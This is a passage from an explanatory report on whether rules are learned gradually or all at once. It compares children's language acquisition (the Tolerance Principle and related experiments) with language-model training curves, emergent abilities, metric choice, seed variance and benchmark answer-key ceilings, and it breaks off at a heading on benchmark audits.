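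The Tolerance Principle's threshold limits how many exceptions a rule can have among the words a child learns, but it is easy to misread as a pass mark. If 100 words can include at most 21 exceptions, at least 79 must follow the rule, and 79 percent looks like an accuracy score. The exceptions, though, are words the child hears and learns, such as "went", rather than mistakes she makes. According to Yang, a child who has learned 79 regular words and 21 exceptions should apply the rule to every new word. If she applied it to only 79 percent of new words, that would count against his theory. For the same reason, a model that fails 20 of 100 items hasn't passed a test set by the Tolerance Principle. The items it failed aren't exceptions if the rule gives the right answer for all of them.

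### Experiments near the threshold

Most real rules have far fewer or far more exceptions than the limit, so they can't show exactly where it lies. In *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, Shi and Emond (2023) tested the limit by playing three-word Russian sentences to 48 infants aged 14 months who weren't learning Russian. For one group, 11 of the 16 sentences came with a second version in which two of the words had swapped places, always in the same way. The other five had no second version and counted as exceptions. The other group heard 10 sentences that followed the rule and 6 exceptions. Most sentences followed the rule in both groups, but only the group with five exceptions was within the limit of 5.77.

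The infants then heard new sentences, some rearranged in the familiar way and some in a new way. Infants often attend longer to something unexpected. Those in the 11-and-5 group looked on average 2.3 seconds longer during sentences rearranged in the new way, which is evidence that they had generalised the rule. In the 10-and-6 group the difference was 0.54 seconds, too small to rule out chance.

That fits the Tolerance Principle, but the evidence is weak. A result that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. When Shi and Emond compared the groups directly, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. They also calculated that the results were only about twice as likely if the groups really differed as if they didn't.

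They also combined these results with three earlier experiments, so the share of sentences following the rule ranged from 50 to 100 percent. The infants' average preference was 1.87 seconds when the share was 100 percent, 1.64 at 80 percent, 2.3 at 69 percent, 0.54 at 62.5 percent and −0.47 at 50 percent. A single step between 62.5 and 69 percent fitted the individual scores better than a straight line, but it explained only about 7 percent of the variation, compared with about 3 percent for the line. With scores this noisy, it is hard to tell whether each infant had learned the rule completely or not at all, or whether most had learned it to some extent.

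Schuler and colleagues got a much clearer result from older children. They taught 15 children, mostly between five and eight years old, nine made-up nouns with made-up plural endings. In one condition, five nouns took the ending "ka" and the other four were exceptions, each with its own ending. In the other, three took "ka" and six were exceptions. The limit for nine nouns is 4.1 exceptions. When the children formed plurals of new nouns, those who had heard four exceptions used "ka" 91.7 percent of the time, and those who had heard six used it 16.9 percent of the time.

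The individual scores are more informative than these averages. Six of the seven children in the four-exception condition used "ka" every time, so the average implies that the seventh used it on about 42 percent of trials. In the six-exception condition, one of the eight children used it every time, and the rest must have averaged about 5 percent. Nearly every child therefore used "ka" always or almost never. However, the experiment doesn't show that N / ln N is the right threshold. "Ka" applied to most of the nouns in the four-exception condition but only a minority in the six-exception condition, so a child who followed the majority would have behaved the same way.

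Twenty adults who learned the same languages used "ka" 65.0 percent of the time in the language with four exceptions and 51.7 percent in the one with six. The regular nouns came up most often, so "ka" had appeared in 75 and 58 percent of the plural sentences, respectively. The adults' rates didn't differ significantly from these, so they may have been reproducing the mixture they had heard. If so, a rate of 65 percent reflects a different way of responding to the evidence rather than partial progress toward a rule.

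It isn't clear why the formula should work in experiments this small. Alves (2022), in *Deriving Dynamical Systems for Language Based on the Tolerance Principle*, points out that in theory it is only approximate, and only for large N. With Yang's original averages for 16 items instead of the approximation, a rule with six exceptions takes 4.67 steps and a full list 4.73, so Shi and Emond's infants should have learned the rule in both groups. The infants also heard every sentence equally often, contrary to Zipf's law. With equal frequencies, a full list would take 8.5 steps on average and a rule with six exceptions only about 5.1.

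Yang acknowledges that when the regular nouns are the most frequent, as in Schuler and colleagues' experiment, listing all nine nouns would be faster, yet the children formed a rule. He calls the principle's success puzzling. The experiments give some support to N / ln N as a description of when children generalise, but they are evidence against search time as the reason.

### Evidence that children learn gradually

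The claim that children learn rules all at once is hardest to defend if it means that they go straight to near-perfect use. In *A First Language* (1973), Roger Brown followed Adam and two other children, Eve and Sarah, as they acquired 14 small grammatical items of English, such as the plural "-s" and the past-tense "-ed". Before the children used an item consistently, they spent months sometimes supplying it and sometimes leaving it out, often in very similar sentences. Yang cites a German study by Gisela Szagun in which children marked the gender of nouns correctly about 80 percent of the time before they were three, and nearly 100 percent of the time before they were five. Few people would say that a two-year-old who is right 80 percent of the time has learned nothing general about German gender.

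Errors like "feeled" occur at a rate of only 8 percent, although we might expect a child who applies the rule to every verb to make them all the time. Gary Marcus and colleagues proposed in 1992 that a memorised form blocks the rule, so children say "feeled" only when they fail to remember "felt". On that account, a child can have a fully general rule and still make few errors. But a low error rate also makes the date of the first error less informative. If a child makes such errors with 4 percent of irregular verbs, and a recording includes 20 irregular verbs, there is a 44 percent chance that it contains no errors. The rule could therefore have been there for some time, or could have been spreading slowly, before anyone recorded a "feeled".

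Children also generalise unevenly to new words. The children in Berko's study did well with "wugs", but only 30 to 40 percent gave the right plural for invented words like "tass" and "gutch", which need "-es". The older children did little better than the younger ones. A defender of all-or-nothing rules could say that "-es" requires a separate rule, or that "tass" already sounds like a plural. Others think that children form new plurals by analogy with similar words. On this view, "wug" is easier because it sounds like "bug", "hug" and "mug", whereas few common words sound like "gutch".

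Young children use only 20 to 40 percent of their nouns with both "a" and "the", but this is poor evidence that they lack a general rule for combining articles and nouns. Supporters of analogy often argue that children begin by learning word by word, and the low percentage might suggest that they have memorised phrases like "the bathroom". Yang replies that most nouns come up rarely and many strongly favour one article, so even a speaker with a fully general rule would seldom use both with the same noun. He calculated that such a speaker would use both articles with 33.7 percent of the nouns used by a child named Adam, and Adam did so with 32.3 percent. For a large collection of printed adult English, the predicted figure was 26.5 percent and the actual figure was 25.2 percent. Yang accepts that children do start by memorising in other areas, such as the past tense.

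Children may also use several methods during the same period. In a 1987 study of simple addition, Robert Siegler found that the same child would remember the answer to one sum, count up from the larger number for another, and count from one for a third. The children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36 percent of the sums, although their average solution times suggested that they always did. In later work, children who discovered a better method kept using the old ones for a long time. Siegler compared this to overlapping waves, with each method becoming more common and then less so.

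Yang uses a similar idea to explain why English-speaking children leave out subjects, as in "want cookies", up to 30 percent of the time until about the age of three. He proposes that the child has two grammars, one that requires a subject and one that, like Chinese, lets speakers drop it when the topic is clear. She uses each with some probability, and the probability of the English one rises whenever it successfully handles a sentence. As evidence, Yang points to Adam, who left the subject out of 114 questions with words like "where" and "how", such as "Where going?", but out of only 6 of the 215 questions that asked about an object with "who" or "what". Chinese has the same restriction. If Yang is right, a child's accuracy can rise smoothly even though each of her grammars is a complete set of rules.

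Researchers also dispute the role of frequency. Under the Tolerance Principle, learning a rule depends on type frequency, the number of different words that follow a pattern. Token frequency, how often those words occur in total, shouldn't matter once the child has learned them. But Jarosz and colleagues (2025), in *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology*, found in three experiments with artificial plurals that both kinds of frequency independently increased how fast people learned and how much they generalised. Kapatsinski (2023), in *Understanding the roles of type and token frequency in usage-based linguistics*, also argues that an account of language learning needs both. Elsner and Smith suggest, from experiments with people and neural networks, that type frequency may only be a proxy for token frequency.

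These findings are a problem for any theory in which type frequency alone determines what people generalise. Yang (2023), in *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, denies ever holding this view. Friedman and colleagues also note that Jarosz and colleagues tested adults, and adults behaved differently from children in Schuler and colleagues' experiment. In an earlier study of 14-month-olds by Koulaguina and Shi, type frequency affected generalisation and token frequency didn't. The results for adults therefore don't establish how children learn, but they are a reason not to assume that all human learners acquire rules in a single step.

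### How a pass mark creates a step

Brown counted an item as acquired once a child supplied it in 90 percent of the places where adult English requires it. This was a sensible way to compare the order in which children learn different items, but it treats a gradual rise as a single event. Suppose a child's use of the plural "-s" rises steadily from 0 to 100 percent over ten months. By Brown's criterion, she acquires it at the end of the ninth month, although nothing special happens then. With an 80 percent criterion, the date would be a month earlier.

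Research on number words uses a similar method. The experimenter asks children for different numbers of toys and sorts them into levels, such as "two-knowers", who can give one or two toys but not three. A common rule is that a child knows a number if she gives it correctly on at least two of three attempts and doesn't often give it when asked for another number. Ignoring that last condition, a child who gives three toys correctly half the time has a 50 percent chance of being classed as a three-knower. A child who succeeds 80 percent of the time would still miss that level about one time in ten. Two children with the same partial grasp of "three" could easily be placed at different levels, and a child who improved slowly would seem to jump from one level to the next.

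Children who pass the highest level may still not have learned all the rules of counting. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) tested children who could already hand over large numbers of objects. Many still couldn't reliably say which number results from adding one object to a set whose size they knew.

Heckman and Zhou (2022), in *Measuring Knowledge*, show that when a child learns a skill depends on how learning is defined. They used weekly records from a programme for children in rural China who were between nine and thirty months old when they enrolled. Each child passed or failed a series of tasks of roughly equal difficulty, such as naming objects in pictures, before moving on to harder ones. Heckman and Zhou distinguish first mastery, when a child first passes a task at some level, from full mastery, after which she never fails at that level. They also measure backsliding, the share of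 tasks she fails after her first pass. A child who fails the first task, passes the second, fails the third and passes the next three would reach first mastery on the second task and full mastery on the fourth, and either could reasonably count as the point when she learned the skill. Her backsliding would be 25 percent, because she failed one of the four tasks after her first pass.

### How averaging hides a step

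In Heckman and Zhou's data, the average pass rate tends to rise gradually within a level and fall when children move to a harder one. But we can't conclude that each child improved gradually, because averaging can make sudden changes look smooth. William Estes explained the problem in 1956, and C. R. Gallistel and colleagues demonstrated it in 2004 with records of individual animals, including pigeons and rabbits, learning to respond to a signal. The group averages rose smoothly, but most of the animals changed abruptly, at different times.

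The effect is easy to reproduce with ten hypothetical learners who each go from 0 to 100 percent accuracy overnight, on days 4, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 18, 22 and 29.

| Day | Learners at 0 percent | Learners at 100 percent | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 percent |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 30 percent |
| 15 | 3 | 7 | 70 percent |
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 80 percent |
| 25 | 1 | 9 | 90 percent |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 100 percent |

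The group's average accuracy seems to improve gradually for a month. On day 20 it is 80 percent, although no learner is anywhere near 80. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that learners spend weeks with a partial grasp of the rule, because ten learners who all improved slowly at the same pace could have produced the same averages.

One solution is to align the records so that day zero is the day each learner changed, and then average them. For these ten learners, the average would be 0 percent before day zero and 100 percent from then on. But the researcher has to choose the day of change carefully. If day zero is the day of a learner's first correct answer, every earlier answer is wrong by definition, and even a learner who was guessing throughout would seem to improve suddenly.

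Looking at one child at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because a child's accuracy is itself an average over words. If she learned the past tense of ten verbs on the ten days in the table, each in a single step, her accuracy would rise through the same percentages. At 80 percent she would know eight verbs but have no rule, like a Case A model that always passes the same items. A researcher would have to ask her for the past tense of verbs she had never heard to find out whether she had a rule.

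## How accuracy rises while a language model is trained

Researchers can observe learning more easily in a language model than in a child. They can save a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint, at any point in training and test it on thousands of sentences made of invented words. The parameters stay fixed during a test, so the model can't learn from it. If models acquired rules in a single step, such tests should be able to detect this.

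### Testing the Tolerance Principle on a model

Friedman and colleagues tested Yang's Tolerance Principle, which limits a rule to N / ln N exceptions, on BabyBERTa. This small model is designed to learn grammar from about as much language as a young child hears, and it learns by predicting hidden words in single sentences.

The researchers made up 10,000 words from random letters. Each training sentence was three of these words followed by the same three in a different order. In sentences that followed the rule, the first two words swapped places, so A B C became B A C, and in the exceptions the last two swapped, giving A C B. For each training set, the researchers trained one new model on four repetitions of the sentences and another on ten.

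Each model was then tested on 1,000 pairs of sentences made of words that did not appear in its training sentences. One sentence in each pair followed the rule, and the other used the order C A B, which never occurred in training. As in BLiMP, the model was right if it assigned a higher probability to the sentence that followed the rule.

With 10,000 training sentences, the Tolerance Principle allows about 1,086 exceptions, or 11 percent. Models often scored well even when the share of exceptions was above the limit. Friedman and colleagues also looked for a sudden drop in accuracy at the limit, by fitting one straight line to the accuracies below it and another to those above it. They tested six sets of results in which the models had learned something and found no significant drop in any.

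Repetition had a large effect. Models trained on 4,000 sentences learned nothing when they saw each sentence four times, even when there were no exceptions, but learned a good deal when they saw each one ten times. They were then about as accurate as models that had seen 10,000 sentences four times each, which is the same total of 40,000. According to the Tolerance Principle, repetition shouldn't matter once the learner has had enough different examples. A defender of the principle could reply that only examples the learner has learned count, and that seeing a sentence four times may be too few for this model to learn it.

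That reply does less to explain the missing jump, because a second experiment also found no jump after ten repetitions. Its training items were strings of 16 ones and zeros, and the rule was that a string starts with 1. The two strings in each test pair differed only in the first digit. Models did better than chance after ten repetitions of only 200 strings. As the share of exceptions rose, accuracy tended to fall gradually, and six more tests found no significant drop at the limit.

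Both experiments therefore count against a step at Yang's threshold in this model, but neither test was ideal. In the first, the second half of a training sentence never began with C, even in the exceptions, so a model could have rejected C A B without learning which words to swap. In the second, a model that had learned only that 70 percent of strings start with 1 could have chosen the 1 in every pair and scored 100 percent, so high accuracy above the limit is weak evidence that the model had a general rule. Each result in the second experiment also averaged three models, which could hide a sudden drop if it came at a different point in each.

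Friedman and colleagues conclude that BabyBERTa learns by a different mechanism from infants, who can pick up a word-order rule from fewer than ten sentences, while the model needs thousands. But the infants had already been listening to speech for 14 months, whereas each model started with random parameters. The evidence that infants learn all at once is also weaker than the evidence that this model doesn't, because the infants' looking times were too noisy to show how much each infant had learned.

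### Whether skills improve in turn or together

Friedman and colleagues tested each model once, after its training. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) followed 48 models with GPT-2's design throughout their training on Wikipedia text. The models differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training text. After every 100 training steps (small adjustments to the parameters), Evanson and colleagues gave the models 96 tests, or "probes", made up of sentence pairs. By the end of training, all 48 models were above chance on 64 of the probes.

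The models tended to learn the 64 skills in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between one model's order and another's. But accuracy on 95 percent of the tests was already rising within the first 300 steps, including tests on which the models took longest to reach their final accuracy. Evanson and colleagues call this parallel learning. In sequential learning, a harder skill would start to improve only after the model had mastered easier ones.

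A model can reach an accuracy cut-off at the same step whether its learning is parallel or sequential. Suppose a model reaches 80 percent on sentences with relative clauses at step 3,000. Its accuracy might have risen steadily from 50 percent since the start, or it might have stayed at 50 percent until step 2,000 and then risen quickly. At step 2,000 the model would be at 70 percent in the first case and guessing in the second, but someone who recorded only when it reached 80 percent could not tell the two cases apart.

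Evanson and colleagues also compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children, aged between 18 months and nearly six years, from an earlier study. The children seemed to learn simple sentences first, then questions like "What did you see?", then relative clauses. On three tests of subject-verb agreement matched to these stages, 46 of the 48 models passed 55 percent accuracy in the same order. If every order were equally likely, about eight would be expected to.

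This agreement covers only three structures, and the criteria for children and models differed. Children counted as having learned a structure if they used it in a sample of about 150 utterances, whereas a model only had to assign a higher probability to the right verb than to the wrong one.

The order also depends on the cut-off. To rank all 64 skills, Evanson and colleagues used the step at which a model reached 90 percent of its final accuracy on a test. By that measure, agreement in simple sentences was one of the last skills the models learned. If a model's final accuracy is barely above chance, however, the cut-off can fall below chance. A model that finishes at 55 percent counts as having acquired the skill at 49.5 percent, when guessing would score 50. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that random fluctuations could make such skills seem to come early.

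Some averages also combined opposite results. On the hardest structure, the models did well when a nearby noun had the same number as the verb, but no better than chance when it had the opposite number. Evanson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models used a shortcut. Early in training the models also favoured plural verbs, so their accuracy on plurals rose sharply and then fell, while accuracy on singulars fell and then rose.

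### How much text different skills need

A model may have nearly finished learning one skill when it has barely begun to learn another. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the standard version, pretrained on about 30 billion. They tested grammar with BLiMP, factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank statements, and language understanding with five SuperGLUE tasks, for which they fine-tuned the models.

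| Skill | When the models improved |
|---|---|
| Agreement between words | Almost entirely between 1 and 10 million words |
| Linking question words to distant parts of a sentence | Mostly between 1 and 100 million words |
| Quantifiers, such as "more than two" and "at least two" | Never learned well, even with 30 billion words |
| Facts about the world | Fastest after 100 million words, and often still improving at 30 billion |
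| Language-understanding tasks | Mostly fastest after 1 billion words, and generally still improving at 30 billion |

Models trained on 100 million words were within 9 points of human accuracy on BLiMP overall, and 300 times as much text added only 6 points. Most of the improvement on the language-understanding tasks came with the additional text, so someone who looked only at BLiMP might have wrongly thought that training was nearly complete at 100 million words.

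These amounts come from one family of models, and other models may need different amounts to learn the same skills. Each result also comes from a separate model that had finished training on its own text, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single model would improve smoothly or in steps between 1 and 10 million words.

### Forgetting during training

More training can make a model worse at some tasks. In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) tested ten models with 3 million to 1.4 billion parameters at 19 points during one pass through the training text. They plotted accuracy separately for each of BLiMP's 67 sets of items and sorted the curves by shape, partly by eye.

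Accuracy most often rose rapidly early in training and then levelled off. But 27 percent of the curves for the study's own four small models, and 22 percent for the six larger Pythia models, either declined after a better start or never settled. In the smaller models, accuracy on some agreement sets rose while accuracy on others fell in nearly opposite patterns, so the average for agreement could stay flat. The three largest Pythia models each finished at 82 percent on the whole benchmark, although a few of their curves had declined during training.

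In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five small GPT-2 models with different random seeds and tracked how well they predicted each of a million tokens in passages they hadn't seen. After 100 steps, nearly everything the models wrote was "the", a comma or a period. Their predictions then came to resemble those based on counts of two-word sequences, and later of three-, four- and five-word sequences.

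During training, many tokens suddenly became easier or harder to predict, and models sometimes forgot a token and then relearned it. Chang and colleagues found that rare tokens were learned later, were more likely to be forgotten, and varied more between runs. A model's predictions can improve overall even as it gives a lower probability to the word that came next in a particular passage, so forgetting in this sense doesn't always mean the model got worse.

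Still, each token's curve was similar across the five runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93 percent of other tokens' curves were. The runs used the training text in different orders, so a particular sentence can't have caused a sudden change that happened at about the same point in all of them. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn some things only after it has reached a certain state, perhaps by learning something else first, though the curves don't show which skills depend on which. Their inference is compatible with Evanson and colleagues' finding that broad grammatical skills improve together, because each of those skills may include narrower ones that the model learns in sequence.

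### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

The best-known claims about sudden learning compare models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost none of a set of arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion. The same happened with LaMDA, a Google model, at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

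In a reply published in 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long and the test uses exact match, so all five must be right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Longer answers exaggerate the effect:

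| Accuracy per token | Five-token answers right | Twenty-token answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent | Almost none |
| 70 percent | 17 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 percent | 12 percent |
| 95 percent | 77 percent | 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 95 percent | 82 percent |

Raising accuracy per token from 50 to 70 percent adds 14 points to the score on five-token answers, and raising it from 70 to 90 percent adds 42. At 50 percent per token, a model would fail every item on a 20-item test of five-token answers about half the time, so it would often seem to have learned nothing. By the same formula, a score of 80 percent requires about 96 percent accuracy per token on five-token answers and about 99 percent on twenty-token answers.

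Quanta Magazine reported that accuracy on addition rose gradually with model size when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for each correct digit. According to *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* in Communications of the ACM, they found no emergence with 25 of 29 common metrics, and the other four give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

Partial credit can hide an inability to do the task. Suppose a model doing addition always gets four digits of a five-digit answer right, but never the one that depends on a carry. It would score 80 percent per digit without getting a single sum right. If it then learned to carry, its per-digit score would rise by 20 points and its exact-match score by 100. The exact-match score would be the relevant one for someone who needed correct sums.

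Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact match could make gradual improvement look sudden, but they noted that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option. They also examined six tasks using cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. Loss fell as models got larger, even among models whose accuracy was still near chance. This supports the idea that accuracy can hide progress, but it doesn't explain why accuracy starts to rise sharply at a particular model size.

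Accuracy on a single multiple-choice item can still jump. The probability of the right option might rise from 10 to 34 percent while a wrong one stays at 35, and the model would keep getting the item wrong until the right option passed 35 percent. But different items would normally reach that point at different times, so this alone wouldn't make accuracy on a whole test jump. In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

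### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some tasks may require a model of at least a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, the successive stages of its computation. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. The result shows how a real threshold could arise, but not that the jumps on ordinary benchmarks have the same cause.

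Accuracy can also jump while a single model is training. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on an artificial language with two kinds of rule. Its grammar determined the order of parts of speech, and its "type constraints" determined which words could go together. For example, a man could walk but a telephone couldn't. The models had to produce sentences, unscramble sentences, and build sentences from given words.

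The models learned to write grammatical sentences in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, they went from almost never combining subjects, verbs and objects correctly to doing so nearly every time. Shortly afterwards, they suddenly got better at unscrambling sentences. Exact match, accuracy per token and the loss on the task all improved, so the jump can't come only from requiring every token to be right. The total loss across tasks fell more smoothly, probably because it averaged over changes that happened at different times.

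The models were slower to learn which properties could apply to which things, such as that a man could be tall. The 900 things and 18,000 properties were divided equally into ten classes, and a property could apply only to things in its own class. For a while, the models chose a suitable property only slightly more than 10 percent of the time, about what they would achieve by ignoring the classes. Their accuracy then rose, and eventually exceeded what they could have achieved by memorising the pairs they had seen.

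Lubana and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, which studies when scattered connections join up into a large network. Each sentence that describes something links it to a property. At first the links form many small clusters. A large cluster starts to form once there are about √(number of things × number of properties) links, or about 4,000 here. A model could then infer that two things belong to the same class and share properties, even if it had never seen some of those things and properties together.

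If that is right, the change should come twice as late in a language with four times as many properties. The delay followed this pattern when the task was to choose suitable descriptions. But when the task was to unscramble descriptive sentences, the delay grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so the change would come eight times as late with four times as many properties. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this difference. The theory therefore only partly explains the results from one artificial language, but the experiment shows that many small additions to a model's training can produce a sudden gain.

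### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A sudden gain between two model sizes may also depend on luck in training. Researchers usually train one model of each size, because large models are expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models with different seeds. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints about each digit's position, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

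At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could still have seen accuracy jump, if one model happened to be in the failing group and the next larger one in the successful group. With other seeds, accuracy would have risen smoothly.

The models still split into groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously. All-or-nothing scoring therefore did not fully explain the split. Success also seemed to require a real minimum size, since highly successful models suddenly appeared at three layers. But most models of that size still failed, so the most common result jumped only in larger models.

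Another experiment tested grammar. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front. A simpler rule, to move the first auxiliary verb, would produce "Can the dog that bark will run?" The questions in the training data all fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data could favour one or the other. On test items where the rules disagreed, a model that used the English rule would score 100 percent and one that used the simpler rule would score zero.

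With six layers, most of the 80 models scored 100 percent and some scored zero. With three layers, the models clustered around 70 percent, and few reached 100. Zhao and colleagues think these smaller models lacked the capacity to learn either rule systematically. The three-layer models are an exception to their claim that each model firmly knows or doesn't know a concept. An average of 70 percent describes most of the three-layer models fairly well, but an average for the six-layer models would fall between those that scored 100 percent and those that scored zero.

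Training runs can split into groups for reasons other than knowledge of the subject. Zhao and colleagues also took Qwen2.5, a pretrained model, replaced part of its final layers with random values, and continued training it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With one mixture, runs of the smaller version split into a group with accuracy near zero and a group at or above 25 percent, the chance level. The models near zero had failed to learn to answer in the multiple-choice format. Loss on the questions, a continuous metric, was also split across the runs, which confirmed that there were two groups but didn't show that one knew more history or law.

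### What an 80 percent checkpoint may be

A checkpoint that scores 80 percent on a grammar test with two options per item might be partway along a single curve, with about the same accuracy on every kind of sentence. Or, as in Case C, it might have fully learned the kinds of sentence that make up three-fifths of the items and still be guessing on the rest.

An intermediate score is more likely to be a mixture when the test covers many skills, as BLiMP does, because models need different amounts of text to learn them. Even a narrow test can combine different learning curves, since subject-verb agreement includes sentences with and without a misleading noun. But the three-layer models that learned to form questions suggest that an intermediate score isn't always a mixture.

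A model with partial accuracy may be improving on every kind of item together, or it may have learned some kinds while still scoring at chance on others. A tester can look for the difference by scoring each kind separately at several checkpoints. In the first case, the scores should rise together as training continues. In the second, further gains should come from the kinds still at chance, while scores on the learned kinds stay the same. Some scores may also be falling, so a checkpoint with 80 percent overall accuracy could be worse than an earlier one on the items that matter to the user.

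When accuracy rises along a single smooth curve, recent progress gives some idea of how soon it will reach 90 percent. But if the task involves a mixture of skills, total accuracy may stay at 80 percent for a long time and then rise quickly when the model begins to learn one of the remaining skills. Training another model with a different seed can help show whether that delay is typical, but few testers could afford to do this for a large model.

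## What the last percentage points represent

When a model's accuracy on a test rises from 80 to 90 percent during training, or from 95 to 99 percent between versions, the model may finally have learned the rule, but it may also have memorised a few more exceptions or become less prone to occasional mistakes. Near the top of the scale, some of the missing points may come from errors in the test itself.

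### Points and errors

A rise in accuracy from 80 to 90 percent halves a model's errors, from 20 in every 100 items to 10. A rise from 98 to 99 percent also halves them, although it adds only one point. Which improvement matters more depends on the use. Someone who corrects every mistake by hand saves ten corrections per 100 items in the first case and only one in the second. Someone who leaves the model to work unattended may care more about the average number of items between mistakes, which doubles in both cases, from 5 to 10 and from 50 to 100.

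On the Rasch model's ability scale, the step from 80 to 90 percent accuracy is also nearly equal to the step from 98 to 99 percent. If all the items are equally difficult, the first takes a gain of 0.81 units and the second takes 0.70. Going from 50 to 51 percent takes only 0.04.

Small gains near 100 percent accuracy are hard to measure. Suppose a tester gives two models separate samples of items and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between them. The tester needs about 200 items per model if the true accuracies are 80 and 90 percent, but about 2,300 per model if they are 98 and 99 percent.

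### Errors in long tasks

The error rate matters most when a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent and uncorrected, a model with accuracy p per step completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ, as with exact-match answers several tokens long.

| Accuracy per step | 100-step tasks completed | Task length with a 50 percent chance of success |
|---|---|---|
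| 80 percent | Almost none | 3 steps |
| 90 percent | Almost none | 7 steps |
| 98 percent | 13 percent | 34 steps |
| 99 percent | 37 percent | 69 steps |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent | 693 steps |

Once errors are rare, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time. In the 2021 discussion of nostalgebraist's blog post, janus used the figures for 90, 99 and 99.9 percent to argue that a small improvement per step could make a hopeless task practical. nostalgebraist replied that writing ordinary text also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly as models grow. One reason is that an odd word rarely ruins a text. Another is that even small models choose an acceptable next word nearly every time, so they are already past the range where small gains make a dramatic difference.

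Mistakes in real tasks are often correlated, and they can often be fixed. If a model finds and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises from 99 percent to 99.9 percent. Mistakes can also cluster. Suppose a model always fails at 1 percent of step types and never at the others. If every task repeats a single type of step 100 times, the model will complete 99 percent of the tasks, rather than the 37 percent expected if mistakes were independent. But one mistake can also cause others. janus pointed out that the GPT models of the time had no way to take back an error, which became part of the text they had to continue.

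### Five ways to gain ten points

To find out why a model's score rose, a tester can compare the items the model failed before with those it fails now, since each possible cause leaves a different pattern.

| What may have changed | What the tester would find |
|---|---|
| The model learned the rule | It now passes nearly all items that need the rule, including new ones with invented words |
| It learned more rare words and constructions | The gains come from items with those words, while other rare words still cause failures |
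| It slips less often | The gains come from items that it used to pass on some attempts and fail on others |
| It memorised items or found a better shortcut | The gains shrink on newly written items, or on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| It agrees more often with wrong answer keys | The gains come from items whose keys experts reject |

These causes can occur together. A model that has just learned a rule will probably also slip less often on items it used to get right by other means. Wrong answer keys need separate treatment because they limit even a perfect model's score.

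### The ceiling set by wrong answer keys

Suppose 5 percent of the answer keys on a test are wrong. A flawless system will disagree with all of those keys, so it will score 95 percent. With t for the share of items that a model truly gets right and w for the share of wrong keys, the expected score on a test with two options per item is:

score = t(1 − w) + (1 − t)w

The second term counts the wrong answers that earn a point because the key is wrong too. A model that is right 90 percent of the time scores 85.5 + 0.5 = 86 percent. If models write their own answers, a wrong answer will seldom match a wrong key, so the same model would score about 85.5 percent. Both figures assume that the model is no more likely to make a mistake on items with wrong keys than on the others.

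As a model improves, wrong keys account for more and more of its apparent errors:

| Truly right | Score with 5 percent wrong keys | Share of apparent errors caused by the keys |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 77 percent | 17 percent |
| 90 percent | 86 percent | 32 percent |
| 95 percent | 90.5 percent | 50 percent |
| 99 percent | 94.1 percent | 84 percent |
| 100 percent | 95 percent | 100 percent |

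It is reasonable to attribute most failures to the model when it scores 80 percent, but at 94 percent most failures would come from errors in the test. When the model's true accuracy rises from 95 to 99 percent, its true errors fall fivefold, but its score rises by only 3.6 points.

A score above the ceiling set by label accuracy is a warning sign. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a collection of telephone speech for training systems to recognise when a speaker has finished. Based on one listener's check of 197 sampled clips, the paper estimates that 97.1 percent of the test's labels are correct. It notes that a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The best system scored 86.13 percent, so wrong labels weren't yet limiting its score.

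### What audits of benchmarks have found

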